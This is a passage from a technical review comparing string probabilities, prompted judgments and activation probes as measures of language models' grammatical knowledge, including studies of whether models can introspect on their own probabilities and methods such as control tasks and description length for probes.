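The methods also succeeded on different kinds of sentences. For example, the yes/no method was less affected by differences in length. Combining it with the introduced probabilities gave better results than either alone, and raised Qwen2 to 1.6 points above the human majority. This suggests that neither method's results are just a noisier version of the other's. But every model did poorly with every method when the bad sentence contained the same words as the good one in a different order.

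### Stress and unlikely formatting

The largest advantage for prompting comes from a study of sentence stress. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs in which the context determines which word a speaker should stress. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is true, but stressing "DRINKS" would wrongly suggest that it serves nothing else there. Other pairs tested answers to questions, corrections, and words such as "too" and "usually".

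He tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. He marked the stressed word in eight ways: capitals, underlining, and HTML and Markdown versions of bold, italics and emphasis. This gave 2,256 pairs.

To measure string probability, Pasternak put the background in the user's message and compared the probabilities of the two sentences as the model's reply:

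log P(good sentence | context) > log P(bad sentence | context)

All 17 models scored above chance on this comparison. Pasternak also ran it without the background, to check whether one of the two sentences sounded more natural on its own. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, but much lower than before, so most of their success depended on the background.

In the smaller models, string probability beat both forced-choice and yes/no prompts, as earlier studies would suggest. Forced choice improved with model size, and it significantly outperformed string probability in five of the 34 combinations of model and forced-choice prompt. Four of these were in the Gemma 4 family, where the advantage was large. Gemma 4 31B had the highest score in the study, 95.3%, and forced choice beat string probability in all six sentence categories for that model. The fifth case was Qwen3.5 27B,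 where string probability was already almost perfect in several categories.

Pasternak suggests that unlikely formatting caused the difference. None of the backgrounds contained formatting, so a model was unlikely to put a bold tag in its reply. In a forced choice, the formatting is already in the prompt, and the model only has to write "A" or "B".

The formatting's low probability alone can't explain the result, because both sentences in a pair contain the same formatting. If the formatting were equally unlikely in both places, it would lower both scores equally. But a model might assign a higher probability to a bold tag before some words than before others, and this difference could outweigh the effect of the context.

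In a second experiment, Pasternak replaced the formatting with ten random strings of symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". If unlikely formatting was the problem, accuracy should fall more for string probability than for forced choice. It did in nearly every model, although string probability still beat chance in all 17. Forced choice had a significant advantage in twelve combinations, up from five.

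String probability often started with a higher score, so it had more accuracy to lose. Pasternak used a regression to control for accuracy in the first experiment, and accuracy still fell less with forced choice. Forced choice also lost less accuracy than string probability in four of the five combinations where it had already scored higher.

The experiment therefore confirms the prediction, but besides changing how likely the formatting was, it also required the models to work out what the symbols meant. This is easier when a model sees "swam" marked in one sentence and "yesterday" in the other, and only forced choice shows both sentences together. The yes/no prompts also contained the symbols and gave near-chance results, which supports this second explanation, although Pasternak notes that those prompts may just have been poor.

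Using the same symbols in the background could separate the explanations, because it should make the symbols more probable to the model. If string probability then caught up, unlikely formatting would be the better explanation, provided that the background didn't also reveal what the symbols meant. Pasternak proposes testing other sentences that models rarely write, such as nonsense, nonstandard dialects and obvious falsehoods.

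### Languages other than English

Hu and Levy's own study contains an early exception. On a set of Mandarin minimal pairs, text-davinci-003 scored about 60% by probability and 80% with forced-choice prompts. They suggest that a model trained mainly for English may handle an isolated Chinese sentence badly, and that the Chinese text in the prompt helped.

Ide and colleagues' results offer some support for this. On 16,000 Chinese pairs, adding a short introduction before the sentence raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points in all six models. That is much less than 20 points, but their models were newer and some had more training in Chinese. String probabilities measured with the introduction were also more accurate than every prompt they tried, so prompting has no general advantage in Chinese.

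Lee and Wang (2026), in *Probability versus Prompting*, found a clear advantage for probability in tests of politeness in Hindi and Korean, where forms in distant parts of a sentence may have to match. Larger prompted models did no better than smaller models scored by probability. This suggests that size doesn't always make up for the demands of a prompt, although comparing different models can't isolate the effect of the method.

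The most detailed comparison is in Ukrainian. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 sentence pairs, using string probability and a forced-choice prompt in Ukrainian. They prompted the models with every pair in both orders and measured how often a model chose the same sentence each time. Ten models did so on fewer than 5% of the pairs, so they almost always chose the same letter in both orders. A model that picked letters at random would have chosen the same sentence about half the time.

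Instruction tuning mattered more than size. No base model was consistent on more than 20% of the pairs, even with 12 billion parameters, while an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion was consistent on 67%.

Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the prompted accuracy of inconsistent models is weak evidence about grammar. Their main example is the base version of Gemma 3 12B, which scored 84.6% despite being consistent on only 19% of the pairs. But their accuracy score averages the model's preference over both orders, so a constant preference for one letter cancels out, as it does in Pasternak's method, and couldn't produce 84.6% on its own. The probabilities behind the model's nearly useless written choices still contained information about the sentences.

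Four models met the consistency limit that the researchers had set in advance. Three showed no significant difference between prompting and probability, and the fourth, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, scored slightly higher by probability (76.6%) than by prompting (73.1%). A model with extra training in Ukrainian, which just missed the limit, scored 98.6% by prompting and 88.6% by probability.

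The averages for all 19 models, in percent, show where the methods part ways.

| Type of pair | String probability | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 95.1 | 83.8 |
| Adjective agreement | 86.9 | 78.5 |
| Nouns after numbers | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| Word forms required by verbs | 76.8 | 64.8 |
| Expressions copied from Russian | 77.3 | 68.1 |
| Forms of address | 15.3 | 32.5 |

Standard Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone by name, so a man called Oleh is addressed as "Olezhe". The models usually gave a higher probability to the sentence with the ordinary form. The special forms are slightly longer on average, but dividing by length raised the score only to 32.3%. The ordinary form of a name is probably also more common in text.

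In the prompt, models were asked which sentence followed the norms of standard Ukrainian, whereas string probability reflects what people write, which can differ from those norms. Most of the copied expressions that models got wrong were ones Ukrainians often use despite the advice of usage guides. A model that gives such an expression a high probability may accurately reflect common usage, even though the benchmark counts its choice as an error.

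## Is a model's judgment a report of its own probabilities?

GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". If a researcher asked a model with these probabilities which sentence was better English, the correct answer, "The moons emerge", would not be an accurate report of the model's own probabilities. Linguists who question native speakers assume that the answers reflect the knowledge the speakers use when they talk. Researchers can check this assumption for a language model by measuring its string probabilities and comparing them with its answers.

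High accuracy on both tests doesn't show that a model's judgments depend on its probabilities. A model may give "The keys to the cabinet are" a higher probability than "The keys to the cabinet is" because it was trained on many similar sentences, and answer a question about the pair correctly because it was also trained on grammar guides. The two results would then agree only because both match the facts of English. Another good model would give the same answer without access to the first model's probabilities.

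### Comparing a model with its twin

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) propose a stricter test. They count a model as introspecting if its answers predict its own string probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. Such a model would have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks.

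For each minimal pair, they calculate two scores:

direct score = log P(good sentence) − log P(bad sentence)

prompted score = average over both orders of [log P(label of good sentence) − log P(label of bad sentence)]

Averaging over both orders cancels a constant preference for one label. When prompts show one sentence at a time, the prompted score is the difference between the two sentences' results.

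Song and colleagues then calculate how strongly one model's prompted scores correlate, across pairs, with its own direct scores and with those of every other model. If a model introspects, its answers should fit its own probabilities best. But a model that doesn't introspect might show the same result, because every model is more similar to itself than to any other.

They therefore measure similarity in two ways. They sort the comparisons into five groups: a model with itself, with a copy trained from a different random seed, with its base or instruction-tuned counterpart, with another member of its family, and with an unrelated model. They also correlate the two models' direct scores.

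The table shows invented correlations between model A's answers and the probabilities of three models.

| Source of the probabilities | Similarity to A | If A introspects | If A does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| A's twin | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| An unrelated model | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If A introspects, its answers in this example depend on its own probabilities plus random noise, so their correlation with each model's probabilities is 0.60 times that model's similarity to A. If A doesn't introspect, its answers depend only on facts about English that all three models have learned to some degree, and they match the twin's probabilities as well as A's own. A researcher who compared A only with the unrelated model would see a large advantage for A in both cases.

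### No advantage in 21 models

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They didn't train the models further for the task. The test sentences were 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Some of the eight prompts asked which sentence was grammatical or acceptable, and others asked which the model was more likely to produce. The main analysis used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because easy pairs leave little room for models to differ.

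All the models scored above chance with both methods, and those with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when prompted. An inability to understand the questions therefore can't fully explain why the models' answers were only weakly correlated with their probabilities. On the 294 pairs, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, so one score accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the other.

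The model's answers also fitted its own probabilities no better than those of closely related models. The correlation was significantly lower only with the probabilities of unrelated models, and the difference was 0.03. Larger models' answers fitted the probabilities of large models better, but they fitted their own no better than those of other large models.

The closest comparison used OLMo models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. For each size, Song and colleagues compared three versions trained on the same data in different orders and a final model that averaged their parameters. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of the other models of the same size.

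Judging grammar might take more sophisticated introspection than predicting a word, so a second experiment had models choose between two last words for a sentence or string. Two sets of 1,000 items came from Wikipedia and recent news. Two more contained nonsense sentences and random strings, such as one that begins "Onoclea click bachelorhood" and ends in either "inadmissible" or "savours". Neither ending is correct, so the scores can't agree just because the models share knowledge of the right answer. Again, a model's choices matched the probabilities of similar models more closely, and its own probabilities had no additional advantage.

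Song and colleagues conclude that prompts reveal real knowledge about language, but that this knowledge is different from the knowledge models use to assign probabilities to strings.

### What the missing advantage rules out

The low correlations are good evidence that the answers were not faithful reports of the probabilities, but they don't rule out a weak connection. In the invented example, introspection gave A an advantage of 0.06 over its twin. If A's answers correlated with its own probabilities at only 0.15, about the level of the OLMo models on the 294 pairs, the advantage would shrink to 0.015, which an experiment could easily miss. Pasternak also cautions that the conclusion rests on null results.

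Song and colleagues also tested for an advantage beyond what similarity would predict. This test is too strict, because if A introspects as in the example, its correlations are exactly proportional to similarity and the test would find no additional advantage. After the adjustment for similarity, a model's fit with itself was in fact about 0.05 lower than its fit with unrelated models or more distant members of its family.

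In the example without introspection, A's correlation with itself is also lower than its similarity would predict (0.54 rather than 0.60). This pattern favors Song and colleagues' conclusion, but poor handling of prompts could also produce it. Their analysis didn't adjust for how well each model handles prompts, and a small model is perfectly similar to itself however badly it answers.

The evidence is weakest for large models. Only the OLMo models had seed twins (models trained the same way from a different random seed), and they were fairly small base models, which usually do worst when prompted. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, even similarity between models didn't significantly predict the correlations on the grammar pairs, so the test probably couldn't have detected a modest effect of introspection. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might give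 a positive result.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did get a positive result by training models to predict their own behavior. Suppose a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers put the same words inside a hypothetical question and asked the model what the second character of its continuation would be. The correct answer was "u". They also asked models whether their answer would be an even number, and whether they would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

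Each model was trained to predict its own behavior, using 30,000 examples of that behavior, and tested on types of prompt it had not seen in training. Other models were trained on the same examples. If the examples contained everything needed for the predictions, the other models should have predicted the first model's behavior equally well.

| Model to predict | Accuracy predicting itself (%) | Accuracy of the other model (%) |
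|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't help GPT-4o much in predicting Llama, as its accuracy leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behavior of the trained GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not on any new predictions about itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

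The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior had limits. Trained models failed to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the length of their response. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Before training in self-prediction, Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behavior about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Song and colleagues tested only models without this training, so their result doesn't show whether a model could learn to report its string probabilities.

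The studies also used different comparisons. Llama and GPT-4o differ considerably, so part of the advantage may come from similarity. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when explaining itself, and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. But two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B explained it about as well as it explained itself, with the older Llama 3 8B scoring 77.0 and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scoring 77.1.

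Similarity between models doesn't easily explain Binder and colleagues' experiment in which GPT-4o's behavior changed. The versions before and after the change were nearly identical, yet the later version's predictions matched its own behavior better than they matched the earlier version's. Of Binder and colleagues' results, this one comes closest to meeting Song and colleagues' standard.

A third difference is the task. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, working out its response and then reading off the requested property. This would explain why self-prediction fails on long responses. Reporting which of two sentences it finds more probable is probably harder for a model than finding the second letter of a response such as "Fuji", because it would have to combine the log probabilities of every token in both sentences, neither of which is its own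 next output.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer a possible reason why training matters. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about things such as a washing machine's noise and price. They never trained it to describe those preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

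During that time, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers, where the model could apparently use it for both tasks. Qwen3 14B normally failed to describe its preferences, but did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. If the same holds for grammar, a model could use a rule to predict words and still be unable to use it when answering questions. The experiment didn't test grammar, and the preferences it studied were much simpler than a language.

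### Newer models and other tests

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a self-prediction advantage in large models without training them for it. In one task, a model predicted a particular word of its own response, from the first to the tenth. Across four tasks, models predicted themselves significantly better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the study did not control for similarity between models, so it can't separate introspection from the advantage a closely related model would have.

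Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models know how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. In one example, a misleading statement added to a math problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts by GPT-5.5 and all ten by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that their answer wouldn't change. Training improved such predictions in three families of open models, but comparisons across models gave no consistent sign of privileged access.

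Another test concerned temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. The researchers propose that introspection should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less.

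Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that, for introspection in a stronger sense, a model must have privileged access to its internal states and also represent them as its own. Self-simulation doesn't require the second condition, because the model only computes a response and extracts a property from it. For a linguist, privileged access alone is probably enough. If a model's answers about sentences reliably depended on its string probabilities, the answers would be useful evidence about those probabilities, whether or not the model represented the probabilities as its own.

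### Should the answer match the probabilities?

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is different from asking how probable it is. Probability can also depend on how common a word or message is, even within minimal pairs. A model that judged only grammar would ignore this, so better judgments could lower the correlation that Song and colleagues measured.

Their prompts about which sentence the model would "produce" are closer to a request for a probability, but they don't specify the context. A chatbot is unlikely to answer a user with either sentence of a typical minimal pair, so its chance of producing one in conversation may differ from the probability it assigns to the sentence on its own.

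Pasternak suggests that prompting and string probability may test different sides of language use, which he compares to comprehension and production in people. A prompt presents the sentence as input for the model to interpret, while string probability treats it as output for the model to produce, and a model need not use the same knowledge for both. A model's judgment could therefore reflect real knowledge of the language without being a report of its string probabilities.

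## How does a probe read linguistic information from activations?

Explicit judgments and string probabilities both come from a model's output. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations instead. If it can tell good sentences from bad ones using only these activations, they must contain some information that separates the two. But part of the probe's success may come from what it learned during its own training, and much of the debate about probing is about how large that part is.

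### From sentences to a score

A probing experiment has four steps:

1. Label a set of sentences, for example as grammatical or ungrammatical.
2. Run each sentence through the model and save its activations at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the saved vectors, without changing the model.
4. Test the classifier on new sentences.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 good sentences from two text collections and made the bad ones automatically by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighboring words. For example, deleting three words turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?"

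Their classifier used logistic regression:

P(good | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation vector and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The term w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Fitting the classifier means finding the w and b that minimize:

−(average log probability of the correct labels) + α × (sum of the squared weights)

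The second term penalizes large weights, with strength α, which makes the classifier less likely to fit accidental features of its training sentences.

Li and Kim used a simpler classifier, the mass-mean probe. It needs only the average activation of the good sentences, μ(good), and that of the bad ones, μ(bad):

θ = μ(good) − μ(bad)

score = θ · x

Here x is the sentence's activation minus an overall mean. A positive score counts as "grammatical". The table gives an invented example in which each activation has only two numbers.

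| Sentence | Activation | Minus the overall mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | (4, 1) | (0.5, −1.5) | 3 |
| Good 2 | (6, 3) | (2.5, 0.5) | 7 |
| Bad 1 | (1, 2) | (−2.5, −0.5) | −7 |
| Bad 2 | (3, 4) | (−0.5, 1.5) | −3 |
| New | (4, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The good sentences average (5, 2) and the bad ones (2, 3), so θ is (3, −1). The overall mean of the four is (3.5, 2.5). Subtracting it from the new sentence's activations leaves (0.5, 0.5), which scores 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, so the probe accepts the sentence. Without subtracting the mean, both bad sentences would also have positive scores (1 and 5), and the probe would accept every sentence.

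Li and Kim compute a separate mean for each token. They compare the activation at a question mark only with activations at other question marks, so the probe can't succeed just by recognizing the token.

### Choosing the layer, the token and the training data

In a model that reads from left to right, "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" produce identical activations up to "dogs", so no probe can separate them before the verb. Li and Kim therefore examine the word where the error becomes clear, the token just before it, and the final punctuation mark. Every sentence has a final mark, but by then the model has also processed everything after the error.

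The best layer varies too. Wang and colleagues fitted a probe to each layer and found that the middle layers generally worked best. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which probed for syntactic structure, the best layer was in the first half of most models. Li and Kim used only the final layer, so their scores may understate how much information other layers contain. If a study tries 30 layers, though, the best score will be somewhat too high by luck. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using their artificial sentences to choose the layer and separate benchmarks to test it.

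The training data determine what the probe learns to detect. Random deletions and insertions don't always make a sentence ungrammatical. When Wang and colleagues had a language model check 5,000 of their sentence pairs, it classified about 94% of the altered sentences as ungrammatical. The errors introduced by these edits were much cruder than most human errors, which makes success on real benchmarks more impressive.

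### Finding trees in the activations

Researchers can also probe for the structure of a whole sentence. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) used syntactic trees that link each word to the word it depends on. In these trees, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains the idea with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one who has no food. In the sentence's syntax tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away.

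The structural probe looks for the same distances between activations:

squared distance between words i and j = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

B is a matrix that transforms the difference between the two words' vectors, and the double bars stand for the length of the result. Hewitt and Manning fitted B on sentences with known trees so that the squared distance between two words matched the number of links between them in the tree. For each new sentence, they built the tree that connected all the words with the smallest total distance.

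The table shows the percentage of correct links in these trees. ELMo is a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| An untrained layer on top of those vectors | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The information was also compact. The vectors had 1,024 numbers, but letting B produce more than 64 or 128 brought no further improvement.

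Averages like these can hide systematic failures. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large and found them biased toward linking words that are close together. When the subject and verb were three words apart, accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. The probes also had difficulty with deeply nested structures, although they generally did much better than a method using distances between unprocessed activations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores each grammatical relation separately, which makes such differences easier to see.

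A word's predictability had little effect on the probes' accuracy, so Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that they should work well on nonsensical sentences. But *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* found that probes trained on ordinary sentences did worse on nonsensical but well-formed ones in every model tested, apparently because they had relied partly on meaning. One type of probe lost 15.4 points on average. Both results may be right, because even a surprising word in an ordinary sentence usually has a meaning that suggests its role.

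### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The main objection to probing is that the classifier may learn the linguistic task from its labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe trained to identify parts of speech could memorize that "walk" is a verb. The activations would then only have to identify the word.

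Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity for memorization. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always count as an adverb. Since these labels follow no rule of language, a probe can only learn them one word at a time. Hewitt and Liang then compared the two accuracies:

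selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results in percent for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes identified real parts of speech equally well, but the large network could memorize almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Shrinking the network helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not.

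Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on memorization.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control-task measure gives higher scores to probes that memorize poorly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Activations that identify words clearly make even random labels easier to learn, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe.

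### Shuffled labels and transfer

In a test of grammaticality, the label belongs to the whole sentence, so random word labels don't suit it. Li and Kim instead shuffled the labels among the sentences used for fitting. They fitted each probe 100 times with the real labels and 100 times with shuffled ones, usually on 1,600 sentences. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than the shuffled version, and by at least five percentage points. They based this margin on probes fitted to activations from just before the error, where there is no grammatical difference. The accuracy of those probes ranged from 2.6 points below that of the shuffled version to 1.7 points above it.

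However, shuffling the labels removes every regularity, including irrelevant ones. If all the ungrammatical sentences in a set were short, a probe that detected only length would do well with the real labels and fail with shuffled ones, so it would pass the test without detecting grammar.

A better control preserves the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies reasoning, where a probe might succeed just by recognizing how far the reasoning has progressed, so its control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. For grammar, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels only among sentences of the same length. A probe that used only length would then do equally well before and after the shuffle.

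Another precaution is to train the probe on one kind of error and test it on another. For example, a probe trained on sentences with "ever" and "any" might be tested on subject–verb agreement. Li and Kim report that their probes transferred across a broad range of grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages. Wang and colleagues trained probes on BLiMP and found that the probes detected inserted, deleted and shuffled words.

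If a probe trained on one set of sentences also works on another, its success on the second set can't come from a shortcut found only in the first, such as a quirk of a template. It could still come from a property that ungrammatical sentences of all kinds tend to share, such as being improbable.

### Measuring the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more training data or a far more complicated rule. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that accounts for these differences.

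Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of P, sending that label takes −log2 P bits, which is close to zero when P is close to 1. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to send the probe.

One method, the online code, includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is:

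L = t × log2 K − sum over later blocks of log2 P(labels in the block | activations)

Here t is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. Each P comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

The invented example below has 100 sentences, each with one of two labels. Each figure in brackets is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a probe gives to the correct labels.

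| Labels | Bits if the probe learns quickly | Bits if it learns slowly |
|---|---|---|
| First 10, without a probe | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Next 30 | 9.7 (0.80) | 22.1 (0.60) |
| Last 60 | 4.4 (0.95) | 4.4 (0.95) |
| Total | 24.1 | 36.5 |

Both probes end up equally good, but the slower one needs about 50% more bits. Sending the labels without any probe would take 100.

Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's task. Using ELMo's word vectors, a probe predicted the random parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy and the real ones with 93.7%. The random labels had the longer description length, as expected, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight and description length in none. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions.

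They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On a test of grammatical relations between words, probes reached 80.9% with the word vectors alone, 90.3% with the first random layer and 94.0% with the first trained one. Untrained layers can therefore raise a probe's score considerably, because they still mix information from neighboring words. The description lengths for the random and trained layers were further apart, at 106,000 and 74,000 bits. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a fairer way to measure what training added than comparing it with guessing.

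### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more fundamental problem. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a linguistic property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known.

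A model computes its activations from the sentence, and computation can't add information about the property being probed. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it almost certainly doesn't lose any either. If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. On this view, finding linguistic structure is no different from learning the task, and researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

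One study compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, to measure how much context contributes. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so BERT's advantage was only about 4% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical relations, the advantage was 12%. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

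In several languages, BERT even appeared to contain less information than fastText. According to Pimentel and colleagues' theory, this is impossible because BERT's activations also identify the word. They attribute the result to probes that had too little training data, and conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted rather than how much there is.

A sentence contains all the information needed to tell whether it is grammatical, so the main question is how much of that computation the model has done. Subject-verb agreement shows how a simple probe can help answer it. "The key is" and "The keys are" are grammatical, while "The key are" and "The keys is" are ungrammatical. A linear probe that received only the number of the noun and the number of the verb could not separate the two groups, because no weighted sum of those features separates them. If a linear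 probe succeeds with the activations, the model must already have combined the two features. An untrained network also combines its inputs, though at random, which is a reason to include one as a baseline.

Description length is one way to measure how easily a probe can extract information. Another is the measure in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), which is how much information a learner can extract from limited data. By this measure, processing a sentence can make more information available, even though it adds none in the classical sense.

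### Holmes

Individual probing studies usually cover a few models and tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 274 such studies and found that only three models had been probed on more than a fifth of the tasks. It introduced a benchmark of 208 English datasets to measure linguistic competence separately from abilities such as following instructions. The datasets cover word forms, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse (how sentences fit together in a text).

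One study fitted linear probes to the last layer of 59 models. The scores varied little across five random seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.02. Selectivity and description length were generally better where the task scores were higher.

The activations contained more accessible information about word forms and syntax than about meaning, reasoning and discourse. Larger models generally did better. Instruction tuning improved the results by an average of 10% for word forms and 5% for syntax, but slightly lowered them for meaning and discourse.

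Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that use context on both sides of a word, such as BERT, outperformed other models in 52% of their comparisons, against 21% for those that process text from left to right. Even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT with 110 million on the parts of speech of very common words.

This difference probably reflects where the information is more than how much grammar each model has learned. In "Love is blind", the later words show that "love" is a noun. BERT's vector for "love" can include that information, but Llama 2's can't. Using only the last layer may put left-to-right models at a further disadvantage if their middle layers contain more information about grammar than the last, as Wang and colleagues found. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture.

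Waldis and colleagues also compared their results with HELM, a benchmark that prompts models for answers. On the BLiMP tasks that both include, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They conclude that prompting can't replace probing. But most of the prompted scores were below chance, so their order may have been mostly noise. The low correlation is good evidence that those prompts failed to measure grammar in those models, but weak evidence about current models, which do well on forced-choice questions about BLiMP pairs.

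## Do probes find grammatical knowledge that probabilities miss?

Probes often separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probabilities do, especially in large models and when the sentences don't come in pairs. It is less certain that they uncover extra knowledge, because researchers train a probe on labeled sentences, while a string probability comes straight from the model. On minimal pairs, where string probability works best, probes have a smaller advantage, and for some constructions they do worse.

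### Three methods on the same sentences

He and colleagues found that probes scored 97% on syntax, about 41 points higher than prompts. They also tested word forms, the border between syntax and meaning, and everyday concepts, such as the fact that a whisk adds air to a mixture and a cup does not. In each area, probes did best on average, string probability came second and prompts came last.

The probes in this comparison used activations from the final layer, since the other two methods also depend on it. This may have lowered the probes' accuracy. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, looked at 56 probing studies that reported where probes worked best, and found that it was most often in the middle layers.

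He and colleagues argue that probing "could serve as a reliable ground truth" for competence. To allow for what a probe might achieve without the model's help, they gave every sentence a random vector with the same mean and spread as the real activations. They trained a second probe on these vectors and used its score to correct the first:

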